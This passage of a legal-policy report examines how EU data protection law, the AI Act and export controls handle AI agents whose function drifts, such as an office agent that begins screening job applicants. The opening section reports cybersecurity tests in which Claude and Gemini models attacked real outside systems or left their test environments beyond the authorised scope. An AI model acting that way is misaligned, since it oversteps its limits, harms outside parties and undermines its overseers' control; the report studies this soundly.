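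In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to a failure of the harness and operations than to a failure of alignment, meaning a fault in the model's own behaviour. By September it had changed its mind and identified two faults in the models: "biased reasoning", or interpreting evidence selectively to justify an action, and "recklessness", or pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Its researchers had rerun the models from various points in the transcripts with altered evidence. Opus 4.7 became much less likely to continue when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 mostly continued even when it saw clearer signs that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. So a mistake about the limits of the exercise explains much of what Opus 4.7 did, but it is a weaker explanation for Mythos 5's behaviour.

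In its first account, in July, Anthropic noted that its most recent model, the internal one, had stopped by itself once it identified the target as real. But that model continued the attack in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

Google says that the Gemini incidents caused no damage and that it doesn't regard them as misalignment. But i24NEWS's *Google Says Gemini Accessed External Companies’ Systems During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) quotes Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, as saying that the incidents show the importance of training models to behave responsibly. Anthropic later regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written, which is a reason for some caution about Google's account of what Gemini believed.

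This kind of behaviour has also occurred when testers gave an agent internet access on purpose. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 used that access to take unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. That rate can't be applied to office agents, whose users don't normally ask them to attack anything. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use and says its released products have safeguards the tests lacked.

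Clearer instructions might have prevented some of the incidents. In July Anthropic thought that Claude probably wouldn't have gone online if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope. The reruns of Opus 4.7 support this, but later tests make it less certain for Mythos 5. In several new exercises Anthropic built, including one whose only solution lay outside the stated scope, Mythos 5 was the most willing of the models tested to act against outside parties or leave its test environment. In a replication of the original exercise, it was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated.

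## When does a new task become a new purpose?

An office agent does new things every day without becoming a different kind of product. If it compares printer prices on Monday and drafts a birthday message on Tuesday, nobody needs to reassess it. Case C is different because an agent that had sorted mail began screening job applicants. Scholars call this function creep. EU law has two tests that might cover it, one in data protection law and one in the AI Act.

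### Function creep

Koops (2021) noted in *The concept of function creep* that hundreds of publications use the term each year, but nobody had written a paper on the concept itself. Koops defines function creep as a change to a data-processing system's "proper activity" that is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore open to dispute. The proper activity is the system's regular job. Function creep makes that job different in kind without people recognising how much has changed.

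This lack of recognition separates function creep from innovation. Koops argues that creep causes concern partly because people haven't recognized that the change needs discussion. If the firm announced that its agent would start ranking applicants, tested it for bias and told the applicants, the agent's job would change as much as in case C, but anyone who objected could say so.

Misuse also differs from function creep, which can happen without anyone breaking a rule. In misuse, a particular person breaks one, such as a manager who has the agent search a colleague's mailbox for private messages. A single odd task isn't creep either, because it leaves the agent's regular job unchanged. In case A, the agent ranks 40 applicants once and then goes back to mail and calendars. The ranking may be unfair to some applicants, but it becomes part of the agent's regular job only if the manager asks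 for one at every vacancy.

An essay published by the AI Now Institute, a US research organisation, argues that we should expect function creep rather than treat it as an exception, because the possibility of adding functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems. This is a fair description of a general office agent, which customers buy because it can do many things. Koops's definition is harder to apply to such an agent, since it may never have had one proper activity to depart from.

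### How police gained access to Eurodac

Eurodac, the EU's fingerprint database for asylum seekers, is a well-documented case. The EU created it in December 2000 to help determine which country must examine an asylum application. Officials could check an applicant's fingerprints against it to see whether the person had already applied elsewhere. The original regulation did not provide for police access, according to the *Opinion of the European Data Protection Supervisor on the amended proposal* (2010). The Supervisor oversees how EU institutions handle personal data.

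In September 2009 the European Commission proposed letting national police forces and Europol, the EU's police agency, search Eurodac when investigating terrorism and other serious crimes. National police would first have to search other fingerprint databases without success, but they could check the fingerprints of people who weren't suspects. The proposal described this as a change of Eurodac's original purpose. The EDPS had serious doubts about the proposal's legitimacy and saw it as part of a wider trend towards giving police access to data collected for other reasons.

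The European Commission's 2010 proposal dropped police access to Eurodac, the EU's asylum fingerprint database, to make it easier to agree on the rest of the asylum legislation. The Commission proposed police access again in May 2012. In *EURODAC* (2012), the European Data Protection Supervisor objected that police could use the database to identify an asylum seeker from a fingerprint at a crime scene, but had no similar data on other groups. The change became law in June 2013 through a regulation that again acknowledges the change of purpose.

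Eurodac has continued to grow. On 12 June 2026 eu-LISA, the agency that runs it, launched a version that also processes facial images and can exchange information with other EU systems for borders, migration and security. *The new Eurodac is coming into force* (2026), published by the Polish data protection authority (UODO), describes the new system as a broader tool of migration policy, which now includes biometric data on children from the age of six.

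Eurodac fits Koops's definition only in part. Opening it to the police was a transformative change, and people contested it, but it was not imperceptible, because the Commission had to publish a proposal with reasons and critics had almost four years to respond before the change became law. In case C, nobody proposes that the agent screen applicants, so nobody has an occasion to object.

### The data protection test

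Under the purpose limitation principle in Article 5(1)(b) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and must not process it further in a way that is incompatible with them. Funta and Kohlenz (2026) point out that this still allows some new purposes. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2019) lists three possible grounds for a change of purpose: consent, EU or national law, and compatibility with the original purpose. Police access to Eurodac, for example, rested on legislation. A firm with neither consent nor a law to rely on must show that the new purpose is compatible.

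Article 6(4) lists five factors to consider, which Thomas Helbing's *Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)*, a lawyer's commentary, explains briefly:

- **Link:** how closely the old and new purposes are connected.
- **Context:** the relationship between the person and the organisation, and what the person can reasonably expect.
- **Nature of the data:** whether it includes specially protected information, such as health data or criminal records.
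- **Consequences:** how seriously the new processing could affect the person.
- **Safeguards:** whether measures such as encryption or restricted access reduce the risk.

The list is not exhaustive and the factors have no fixed weights, so two careful lawyers can reach different answers.

In case C the firm would have to make this assessment. As Nannini and colleagues report, the Spanish data protection authority's guidance of February 2026 confirms that an agent's autonomy doesn't relieve the organisation using it of legal responsibility. The agent uses two sets of personal data: the applications and its record of which messages the manager opens and answers.

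| Factor | Applications | Record of the manager's habits |
|---|---|---|
| Link | Close, since people apply in order to be considered for a job | Weak, since the agent kept the record to sort mail |
| Context | Applicants expect a comparison, but not one based on which employers the manager already knows | The manager expects a convenient inbox |
| Nature of the data | Mostly career details, sometimes health or trade union membership | Ordinary work data |
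| Consequences | Possible loss of a job opportunity | Slight for the manager, serious for applicants |
| Safeguards | None aimed at the screening, because nobody knows about it | The same |

The firm would struggle to defend its use of the manager's habits, because four of the five factors count against it. But it can reasonably argue that screening is the original purpose of the applications, since people sent them so that the firm could choose among them. If so, the compatibility test doesn't apply to the most serious part of case C. Purpose limitation concerns why the firm collected the data, whereas Annex III concerns what a system is for, so an agent can take on a high-risk function without using data for a new purpose. Other parts of the GDPR, such as its rules on automated decisions, could still apply.

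The Spanish guidance may offer more practical help. It requires organisations to keep an agent's memory separate for different activities and users, and to strictly limit how long the agent stores it. If the firm had kept notes about mail habits separate from anything related to recruitment, the agent would have had less information on which to base a preference.

### Substantial modification under the AI Act

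The AI Act's test is whether a system has undergone a substantial modification. Under Article 3(23), this means a change after the system is on the market or in service that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also do at least one of two things:

- affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, such as those on accuracy, logging and human oversight
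- modify the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

A substantially modified high-risk system counts as a new one and needs a new conformity assessment.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a retailer that buys a high-risk system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The HR department later uses it to evaluate employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses video. If the provider had not anticipated these changes, they would probably amount to a substantial modification. Promotion is a separate use in Annex III, and the new data and video analysis could also affect the system's accuracy and fairness.

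Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might extend the system to all its vacancies, retrain it each year on recent applications, or lower the shortlist cut-off in a settings menu. Lowering the cut-off changes neither the code nor the training data, but it can change the risk to applicants. Schnurr thinks a move from one Annex III use to another can be assumed to be substantial, but is less sure about a system that expands within one listed use. In June 2026 the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on the question.

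Planned changes don't count as substantial modifications, so the provider has some control over what will later qualify. For systems that continue to learn after they are on the market, Article 43(4) explicitly excludes changes that the provider determined in advance, assessed and documented. A provider can therefore assess a wider range of behaviour at the start to avoid repeating the assessment later.

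The Act's concept comes from EU product safety law, which the Commission explains in its non-binding Blue Guide on product rules. As Nannini and colleagues summarise the Guide, a software change makes a substantially modified product only if it meets all three of these conditions:

1. It alters the product's intended functions, type or performance in a way that the initial risk assessment did not anticipate.
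2. It changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.
3. Someone makes the modified product available on the market or puts it into service.

Case C arguably meets the conditions on function and risk, because the agent now affects who gets a job. But nobody has supplied the product again, since the same copy has run at the same firm throughout. Nannini and colleagues regard this mismatch between separate product releases and continuous change as the deepest structural tension in the current rules. Article 3(23) is easier to apply here because it doesn't require a new release. It also doesn't specify who or what must cause the change, so a change in an agent's stored notes could qualify.

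But the office agent was not high-risk when its provider sold it for email, scheduling and summaries, so it never had an initial conformity assessment. Schnurr points out that general-purpose systems usually lack this assessment as a reference point, so the substantial modification test can't work for them in the same way. A separate rule in Article 25 covers changes to the intended purpose that make such a system high-risk, and determines who takes on the provider's duties.

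### Three kinds of change in a high-risk agent

The test is easier to apply if the provider sold the agent for recruitment and assessed it as high-risk. Nannini and colleagues distinguish three ways such an agent can change while in use.

*Anticipated adaptation* includes choosing from a documented set of tools, using information from the current session and looking up documents. A hiring agent adapts in this way when it reads a new job advertisement and compares applicants with it. Such adaptation is not a substantial modification if the provider foresaw, tested and documented the behaviour and assessed its risks.

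*Continued learning* changes the model itself, for example when the provider trains it on recruiters' ratings. The change may be a substantial modification if the original assessment didn't cover it.

*Emergent drift* includes new ways of using tools, gradual changes caused by memory that lasts across sessions, and strategies for avoiding human oversight. A hiring agent that learned to favour applicants from familiar employers, as in case C, would be an example. Nannini and colleagues consider this the hardest kind because the provider may not know that the agent has changed.

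Some cases fit two descriptions because the division depends partly on what the provider anticipated and partly on how the change happens. If a provider had foreseen that memory would affect rankings and tested how much, the same preference might count as anticipated adaptation. Two identical agents could then behave the same way after six months, but only one would need a new assessment.

### Does drift keep high-risk agents off the market?

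Nannini and colleagues conclude that providers cannot currently place high-risk agents with untraceable drift on the EU market. They reason that a provider who can't tell whether an agent still behaves as it did when assessed can't show that the agent meets the requirements on logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and monitoring after sale. They call this "the current legal position, not a future regulatory risk".

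They are wrong about the timing. They wrote in April 2026, before the high-risk requirements were due to apply, and the EU has since postponed those requirements to December 2027 for most Annex III systems (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). Until then, these requirements don't prevent a provider from selling a hiring agent that drifts.

After that date, the text supports the argument better. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events relevant to identifying situations that may result in a substantial modification. A provider whose logs could not reveal drift would have trouble meeting that requirement. But no article prohibits drift itself or requires an agent to behave exactly as it did when it was assessed.

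The conclusion therefore depends largely on what "untraceable" means. If it describes an agent that leaves no usable record, the conclusion is almost true by definition, and a provider can avoid the problem by keeping proper logs. Nannini and colleagues seem to mean something broader. They argue that a provider can't distinguish real drift from normal variation in a language model's answers unless it can replay the agent's tool choices and memory updates. They add that nobody has yet published adequate methods for evaluating multi-agent systems. Many current products would fail on this reading, but the conclusion then depends on a claim about the state of technology as well as on the law. Part of their evidence is Rath's drift index, which they call an empirical study although it rests on simulated workflows.

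A provider could respond that the Act requires oversight in proportion to an agent's risks and autonomy, not proof that nothing has changed. It could also try to plan for drift under Article 43(4) by stating in advance that the agent's preferences will adapt to each recruiter. That would work only if the provider set limits and tested the agent within them, because a statement that preferences may change does not determine any particular change. It is also unclear whether an agent that stores notes while its model stays the same counts as continuing to learn.

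The provider's best response is probably to change the product. The provider could erase the agent's notes after each vacancy and restrict it to a fixed set of tools, which would remove the cause of the preference in case C. The agent would be less convenient and might still combine its tools in unexpected ways, but the provider would have much less drift to trace. So the conclusion is more plausible as a limit on how providers can design hiring agents than as a reason to keep them all off the market.

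### Small steps

Small changes can add up to a large one even if each passes its check. Suppose a hiring agent starts by giving 60% of its shortlist places to applicants from employers the recruiter doesn't know. Each month the provider compares the agent with the previous month's version and accepts any change of less than three percentage points. If the share falls by two points a month, the agent passes every check, but after a year the share is 36%. If the provider had compared each version with the original, it would have found a four-point difference in the second month, which is over the limit.

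The wording of Article 3(23) supports comparing a system with its original version, because it refers to the initial conformity assessment. But it also defines a modification as "a change" that has certain results, and a provider could argue that no single month's change had those results. Schnurr suggests periodically reassessing whether many small updates have together become substantial, but warns that this would add to the cost of compliance. The think-tank project behind Schnurr's paper had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, and Schnurr favours a light regime that generally keeps routine updates outside the test, but still sees a gap here.

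Periodic reassessment would help with the hiring agent, but the general office agent in case C has no assessed version to return to. Its original description also remains accurate, so someone who compared the agent with that description each month would find nothing to report. The agent sorts mail by importance in both March and June, even though by June it has pushed most applicants onto the second page.

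Data protection law has a fixed starting point, the purpose for which the firm collected the data. But the firm collects each new application for recruitment, so the starting point is new for every applicant. For people who apply in June, the firm has not departed from any earlier purpose. They could complain that the firm never told them about the screening, but only if they found out about it.

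The Commission's draft guidelines count an agent's linked actions together if they serve a high-risk purpose, as the law firm Arthur Cox notes. But this does little to address steps spread over several months when neither the provider nor the firm using the agent intended it for recruitment.

People can cause the same gradual shift even when the agent itself does not drift. In another of Schnurr's examples, a company gives all its employees a general assistant, and HR staff use it to summarise CVs. Some then ask it to systematically compare the candidates' skills and experience, but still rank the candidates themselves. Schnurr finds it unclear whether this gives the assistant a high-risk purpose. The staff may never raise the question, because each request looks much like the one before.

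## Who is responsible under the AI Act when the purpose changes?

If the HR staff in Schnurr's example have given their assistant a high-risk purpose, their employer takes on the duties of the company that made the assistant. Article 25 of the AI Act treats a customer or other party that changes a system's purpose in this way as the provider of a high-risk system. The employer must then manage the system's risks, draw up technical documentation, carry out a conformity assessment and register the system, even if it bought the assistant ready-made and knows nothing about the model's training data. Like the other high-risk rules, Article 25 doesn't apply yet.

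### Three ways to become the provider

Under Article 25(1), a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider if it does any of the following:

- (a) It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A recruitment agency would do this by selling another company's CV-ranking tool under its own brand, although the two can divide the duties differently by contract.
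- (b) It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- (c) It modifies the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

Points (a) and (b) apply only to systems that are already high-risk. An office agent sold for email, scheduling and summaries is not high-risk, so a firm that buys it can become its provider only under point (c).

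Point (c) explicitly covers general-purpose systems and requires no technical change. In Schnurr's clearest example, a company connects its software to a general-purpose chat system and writes a prompt template for recruitment. The software sends the template with a job description and a batch of CVs, and gets back a ranked shortlist. The chat system is unchanged, but the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system by giving it a new purpose.

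It is less clear whether a firm modifies a system's purpose just by using it differently. In *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, Hacker and Holweg (2026) argue for a broad reading of point (c), based on the deployer's purpose. On this reading, a firm that uses a general agent for employment decisions generally becomes the provider of a high-risk system, while the original company does not. A doctor who used a general chatbot for diagnosis would also become a provider.

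On a narrower reading, the firm would have to adopt the new purpose in some lasting way, for example through a prompt template, a written procedure or an instruction to staff. The Act already treats use outside the intended purpose as misuse, and if every misuse also modified the purpose, the two concepts would largely overlap. Schnurr is also concerned that a low threshold could turn many deployers into providers. In one of Schnurr's examples, university staff use a general assistant to draft exam questions and sample answers, then grade the students' work by hand. It isn't obvious that the university should have to carry out a conformity assessment for this. But the narrow reading would let a firm rank applicants every week and avoid the provider's duties by never writing down a procedure. The wording of point (c) allows either reading.

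Point (c) also doesn't apply if the agent was high-risk from the start. Under the Commission's draft classification guidelines, an agent advertised for any office task without limits is high-risk from the start. The company that sells it remains the provider, and a firm that uses it for hiring is only a deployer. Hacker and Holweg, who wrote a month before the draft appeared, argue that a general purpose alone can't make a system high-risk, partly because point (c) would then be redundant. This is a good argument against treating every general-purpose system as high-risk, but it is weaker against the draft, because point (c) would still cover agents whose providers had excluded high-risk uses.

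### What the original provider still owes

The 2026 amendment rewrote Article 25(2), which covers the original provider's position after someone else takes over its role. Under the official text on EUR-Lex, the original provider stops being the provider "of that specific AI system". It must cooperate closely with the new provider and give it the information, technical access and other help it needs to comply. Where relevant, this includes:

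- technical documentation sufficient to assess whether the system meets the high-risk requirements
- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

The 2024 version included the general duty to cooperate, but not this list. A firm that becomes the provider of an office agent could now ask, for instance, whether the agent is known to favour applicants who write fluently, and could request access to test it on sample applications. In June 2026, Schnurr called for guidance on what documents and access a new provider can expect, and the list provides part of that guidance. It doesn't settle how far the original provider may withhold trade secrets, which Article 25(5) protects in general terms.

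The Act makes an exception where the original provider has "clearly specified" that its system "is not to be changed into a high-risk AI system". This should be read as lifting only the duties to cooperate and hand over documentation, which are all that the rest of the sentence refers to. Read literally, the exception would also cancel the rule that the original provider stops being the provider. The legislators can't have meant that, because a company that had ruled out high-risk uses would then remain responsible for a system that a customer had made high-risk, while a company that had said nothing would not.

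Schnurr asks where a provider must put such a restriction, what form it must take, and whether the provider also needs technical safeguards to support it. An agent might rank job applicants for anyone who asks, even though page 30 of its terms of service forbids this. The draft classification guidelines cover how such exclusions affect the risk tier, but not how they affect the duty to cooperate.

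A provider that clearly and consistently excludes high-risk uses keeps its agent out of the high-risk tier and doesn't have to help a customer that uses the agent for hiring anyway. That customer may have duties it can't fulfil. Article 10, for example, sets requirements for the data used to train and test a high-risk system, and the customer may know nothing about that data. In practice it would have to stop using the agent for hiring. This is reasonable if the customer knowingly ignored the provider's warning, but less so if the agent started ranking applicants without anyone asking. Gardhouse and colleagues argue more generally that agents widen the gaps between what model providers, system providers and deployers know.

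The firm might get some help under Article 25(4), which requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the necessary information and assistance. The 2026 amendment extended this requirement to suppliers of AI models. Article 25(4) has no exception for suppliers that have ruled out high-risk uses, but Schnurr finds it unclear whether such a supplier still has to cooperate when its system becomes part of a high-risk one.

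### The deployer's duties and personal use

Article 26 sets the duties of a firm that uses a high-risk system. The firm must:

- follow the provider's instructions for use
- assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority
- ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the system, and if it may pose a risk, suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities
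- keep the logs under its control for at least six months
- tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps to make decisions about them.

Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. A firm that becomes the provider under Article 25 also has these duties if it keeps using the system.

Article 26 doesn't require the firm to monitor an agent until the agent is high-risk. In case C, monitoring might have revealed that the agent was screening applicants, but the firm didn't have to monitor it while it officially only sorted mail. Article 4, which applies to all AI systems, requires the firm to support its staff's AI literacy. The 2026 amendment clarified that the firm need not guarantee any particular level of literacy.

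The Act exempts individuals from the duties of deployers when they use AI for purely personal, non-professional activities. A parent who asks an agent to compare babysitters is probably exempt, but a manager who uses one to rank job applicants for a firm is not, even on a personal account. The exemption mentions only deployers, whereas Article 25 can turn any "other third party" into a provider, so the parent might still take on a provider's duties. That would be odd, because those duties are heavier than the ones the exemption removes.

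### Modifying the model

A company that modifies a general-purpose model, rather than a system built on one, can become a model provider under a separate test. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, this happens if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is further training that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the original training took 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the threshold would be 10<sup>25</sup>, which is far more than an ordinary firm could afford.

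In cases A, B and C, nobody retrains the model. According to Hacker and Holweg, prompting, calling tools, retrieving documents and coordinating several agents don't count as significant modifications of the model, so most companies that build agents don't become model providers. They suggest that a smaller modification could still count if it significantly changed the risk, but accept that this is uncertain until the Court of Justice rules.

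Schnurr also discusses companies that modify a model only for internal use. A recital to the Act indicates that they don't have to take on a model provider's duties unless the model has systemic risk, is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights. A firm that modified a model to select job applicants couldn't rely on this exemption if it crossed the threshold, because the model would affect people's rights.

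### The three cases

Case A is the easiest to fit into Article 25 because a manager asks for the ranking. On the broad reading of point (c), this request makes the firm, not the manager, the provider of a high-risk system, because staff use the agent under the firm's authority. A firm that had forbidden such requests might argue that the manager acted without that authority.

The broad reading is hard to apply to a single request. A provider must complete the conformity assessment before the system goes into service, but the agent can rank 40 applications in about a minute. The firm would be in breach almost immediately, and the rule would effectively ban the request. It is also unclear whether the firm would remain the provider after the manager went back to using the agent for email. On the narrow reading, the manager has only misused the agent, which stays outside the high-risk tier.

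In case B, the manager never asks for a ranking, but the firm has arguably still modified the agent's purpose, because filling a vacancy is recruitment no matter who chooses the steps. Private law offers some support for holding the firm responsible. Hacker and Holweg cite a case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for misleading information its chatbot gave about bereavement fares. The airline had tried to present the chatbot as a separate agent, but the tribunal treated it as part of the website. They also cite model rules from the European Law Institute that attribute a digital assistant's acts to the person who uses it.

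But being responsible for what an agent does is different from having changed its purpose. The manager may have expected the agent to collect the applications and let a person choose whom to interview. Article 25(1) applies to distributors, importers, deployers and other third parties, and an agent is none of these. If the agent alone turned the task into a selection, nobody the article covers has modified the purpose. Schnurr concludes that point (c) is poorly suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour without anyone deliberately deciding to use them for it.

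It is even harder to find someone who modified the purpose in case C. The manager only read and answered email, and the firm only left the agent running. If the IT department later discovered that the agent was pushing applicants onto the second page and decided to keep the feature, that decision could count as modifying the purpose. Until then, the firm would have made no decision about screening applicants. The company that designed the agent's memory was better placed to foresee the problem, but Article 25(1) doesn't make it responsible for a purpose it neither declared nor adopted.

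| Case and reading | Duties of the agent's original provider | Duties of the firm |
|---|---|---|
| A: the request modifies the purpose | Cooperation, unless it clearly ruled out high-risk uses | Provider's and deployer's duties |
| A: the request is only misuse | No high-risk duties | No high-risk duties |
| B: asking the agent to fill the vacancy modifies the purpose | Cooperation, unless it clearly ruled out high-risk uses | Provider's and deployer's duties |
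| B: only the agent makes the task a selection | No high-risk duties | No high-risk duties |
| C: the firm discovers the screening and keeps it | Cooperation, unless it clearly ruled out high-risk uses | Provider's and deployer's duties from that decision on |
| C: nobody decides anything | No high-risk duties | No high-risk duties |
| A, B or C: the agent was already high-risk because of how the provider advertised it | Provider's duties | Deployer's duties |

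If nobody has a high-risk duty, applicants must rely on other laws, such as data protection and anti-discrimination rules. They may not learn that an agent was involved. The Act requires providers to ensure that people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, but Hacker and Holweg think this doesn't cover an email that an agent writes and sends. On that view, the six people invited to interview in case B need not be told that an agent chose them.

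High-risk systems already on the market before December 2027 have a grace period that ends only when their design changes significantly. A firm seems to have a weak claim to this grace period for an older agent that it first used for hiring in 2028, because the agent wasn't a high-risk system when the period began. The firm might argue that the grace period still applies because a manager's request to use the agent for hiring doesn't change its design.

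### Proposals from CERRE and from Hacker and Holweg

Schnurr wrote for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include regulators, companies and universities. The paper recommends that the AI Office issue guidance on when the use of a general-purpose system makes it high-risk, including when staff gradually start using it for high-risk work. It also recommends that the guidance explain how point (c) applies to agents whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour.

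Schnurr would also like guidance on who is responsible when several systems together create a risk. In one example, a hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates a patient's surgical risk, and the systems that advise on anaesthesia and monitor recovery rely on its estimate. A routine update improves the first system but changes the meaning of its scores, so the recovery monitor may work less well even though nobody has changed it. An office agent that delegates work to other agents could cause a similar problem.

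Schnurr also recommends guidance on which companies should notify and monitor each other. The Act doesn't appear to require a firm that has modified a system to tell the original provider, and a provider with many customers may be unable to monitor how they all use its product.

These are sensible questions, but Schnurr mostly leaves the answers to the AI Office. Guidance could specify whether the broad or narrow reading of point (c) applies, which would largely settle case A. Guidance would help less in case C, because it can't make someone responsible for a change in purpose if the Act requires a person to have made that change.

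Hacker and Holweg make three proposals about the Act. The first is a mandatory oversight schedule for agents in high-risk contexts, with minimum intervals between reviews, a defined scope and written results. They acknowledge that people may not be able to follow an agent in real time and that monitoring may need to be partly automated. A monthly review could have caught the gradual change in case C, but it would come too late in case B, where the interviews might be over within days. If the schedule applied only to agents already known to be high-risk, the firm in case C would have no duty to follow it.

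Their second proposal concerns products covered by EU safety law. Whether software counts as a medical device depends on the manufacturer's stated purpose, so a doctor who uses a general agent for diagnosis doesn't turn it into one. Hacker and Holweg want the Act or its guidelines to make clear that the doctor still becomes the provider of a high-risk AI system. This would cover a dangerous use that might otherwise escape the high-risk rules. But the Act relies on medical device law for the conformity assessment, and it is unclear how the doctor could follow that procedure when the agent isn't legally a medical device. Hacker and Holweg also want the rule to cover machinery, but the 2026 amendment has since moved machinery to a part of the Act where Article 25 doesn't apply.

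The third proposal would extend the duty to cooperate under Article 25(2) to the providers of general-purpose models. A firm that became the provider of an office agent could then ask the model's developer for information about training data that the company that sold the agent may not have. The amended Article 25(4) partly meets this need because it now covers suppliers of models. However, it relies on a written agreement, and a firm that bought a finished agent may have no contract with the model's developer. Model developers could object that they would have to answer requests from thousands of firms whose staff had used an agent for the wrong task.

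Hacker and Holweg also consider a new legal category for widely used general agents, with duties similar to those for general-purpose models. Whoever assembled such an agent would have to address its risks once, instead of leaving them to each customer. These duties would apply to the company that designed the memory in case C. Hacker and Holweg decide against the category for now, partly because they think most of the risk comes from the underlying model, which the Act already regulates, and partly because of the cost to small companies. The first reason is less convincing for case C, where the harm comes from the agent's stored notes and the model hasn't changed.

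The Commission has promised guidelines on responsibilities along the AI value chain and on substantial modification, but it appears not to have published either by early December 2026. Both are on its list of planned guidance, reproduced in the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

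## How do export controls reach items that are on no list?

Article 25 of the AI Act gives a firm the provider's duties only if the firm changes the system's purpose, and in case C nobody at the firm does. Export control law, by contrast, can impose a duty on a seller because of what a customer intends. Under a catch-all control, a manufacturer may need a government licence to sell a pump to a customer who wants it for a weapons programme, but not to sell an identical pump with the same manual to the next customer.

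### Lists and catch-all controls

Export controls cover dual-use items mainly by listing them, rather than by regulating their end use. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, explains that control lists identify items by their technical specifications. The EU's list, Annex I to its dual-use regulation, is based on internationally agreed controls, according to EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*. The US has a similar list, the Commerce Control List.

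Both lists contain an entry for pumps that can handle corrosive chemicals. A seal-less pump is listed if it can move more than 0.6 cubic metres an hour and every surface that touches the chemicals is made of certain resistant materials, such as titanium or glass. An EU manufacturer needs an authorisation to send such a pump to a shampoo factory outside the EU, even if nobody doubts that the factory makes shampoo. The authority considers end use later, when it decides whether to allow the export. In this respect, a control list is closer to the AI Act's computing threshold for general-purpose models than to the uses in Annex III.

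*Areas and Priorities for US and EU Export Control Cooperation* (Wolf, Kilcrease and Helder, 2022) describes three kinds of export control: those on listed items, on named end users and on end uses. The US Entity List, for example, names companies that exporters need a licence to supply, sometimes even with ordinary goods. End-use controls also cover unlisted items going to customers that no government has named.

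Control lists are convenient for exporters, who can check a pump's data sheet against the list without investigating the customer. But a weapons programme can get round a list, for instance by buying a pump that falls just short of the listed specifications.

Iraq made this weakness obvious by buying machine tools, furnaces and other industrial equipment from Western companies in the 1980s, partly through front companies, and using some of it in its weapons programmes. In December 1990, four months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, President George H. W. Bush announced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative (EPCI). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the resulting catch-all controls as a way to regulate widely available items that could still help someone build missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Listing all such items would have required licences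 for a huge amount of harmless trade. The EU included a catch-all in its first common dual-use rules, adopted in December 1994.

### The US rules

The US rules are in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers. The main catch-all controls are in part 744:

| Section | Forbidden end use or end user | Items and destinations | Licence policy |
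|---|---|---|---|
| 744.2 | Nuclear explosives and many other nuclear activities | Any item, to all but a group of exempt countries | Depends on a list of factors |
| 744.3 | Rockets and drones with a range of at least 300 km, or of any range if they are for delivering nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Any item; the range rule covers a listed group of countries, the delivery rule almost the whole world | Denial if the export would make a material contribution |
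| 744.4 | Chemical or biological weapons | Any item, worldwide | Denial if the export would make a material contribution |
| 744.21 | Military use or users | Any item for Russia and Belarus; only certain listed items for Burma, Cambodia, China, Nicaragua and Venezuela | Denial for Russia and Belarus, with exceptions for food and medicine; presumption of denial for the others |
| 744.22 | Military intelligence | Any item, for Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and two further groups of countries | Presumption of denial |

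"Any item" means any item subject to the EAR. This includes US-origin goods, software and technology, and some foreign-made items.

The first three rules have the same basic structure. Under eCFR's *Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses*, for instance, an exporter needs a licence if it knows, at the time of export, that the item will be used directly or indirectly in one of the forbidden activities. An exporter can "know" this without being certain. The nuclear rule also covers some civilian work, such as producing heavy water or separating isotopes, even at sites under international inspection.

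The missile rule, eCFR's *Restrictions on certain rocket systems*, explicitly requires a licence when an exporter knows that an item is for rockets in one of the listed countries but can't determine their range. Exporters therefore can't avoid the rule by not finding out the range. BIS's *Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses* has no range test and applies worldwide.

The military rule is a catch-all only for some countries. In the December 2024 text of BIS's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, a sale to the Russian army needs a licence whatever the item is, but a sale to the Chinese army needs one under this rule only if the item is on a special list. The February 2025 text of BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* has no such list for China in its rule on military intelligence. In July 2024, BIS's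 *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* proposed changing these rules and adding a control on "military-support" end users.

All five rules also apply after an item has left the United States. They cover reexports from one foreign country to another and "transfers (in-country)", which the EAR define as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country. If a foreign company buys US pumps for a dairy and later moves them to a missile workshop in the same country, it may need a US licence. US export law can therefore respond to a change of function after the sale, but the rules still depend on what someone knows about the new use.

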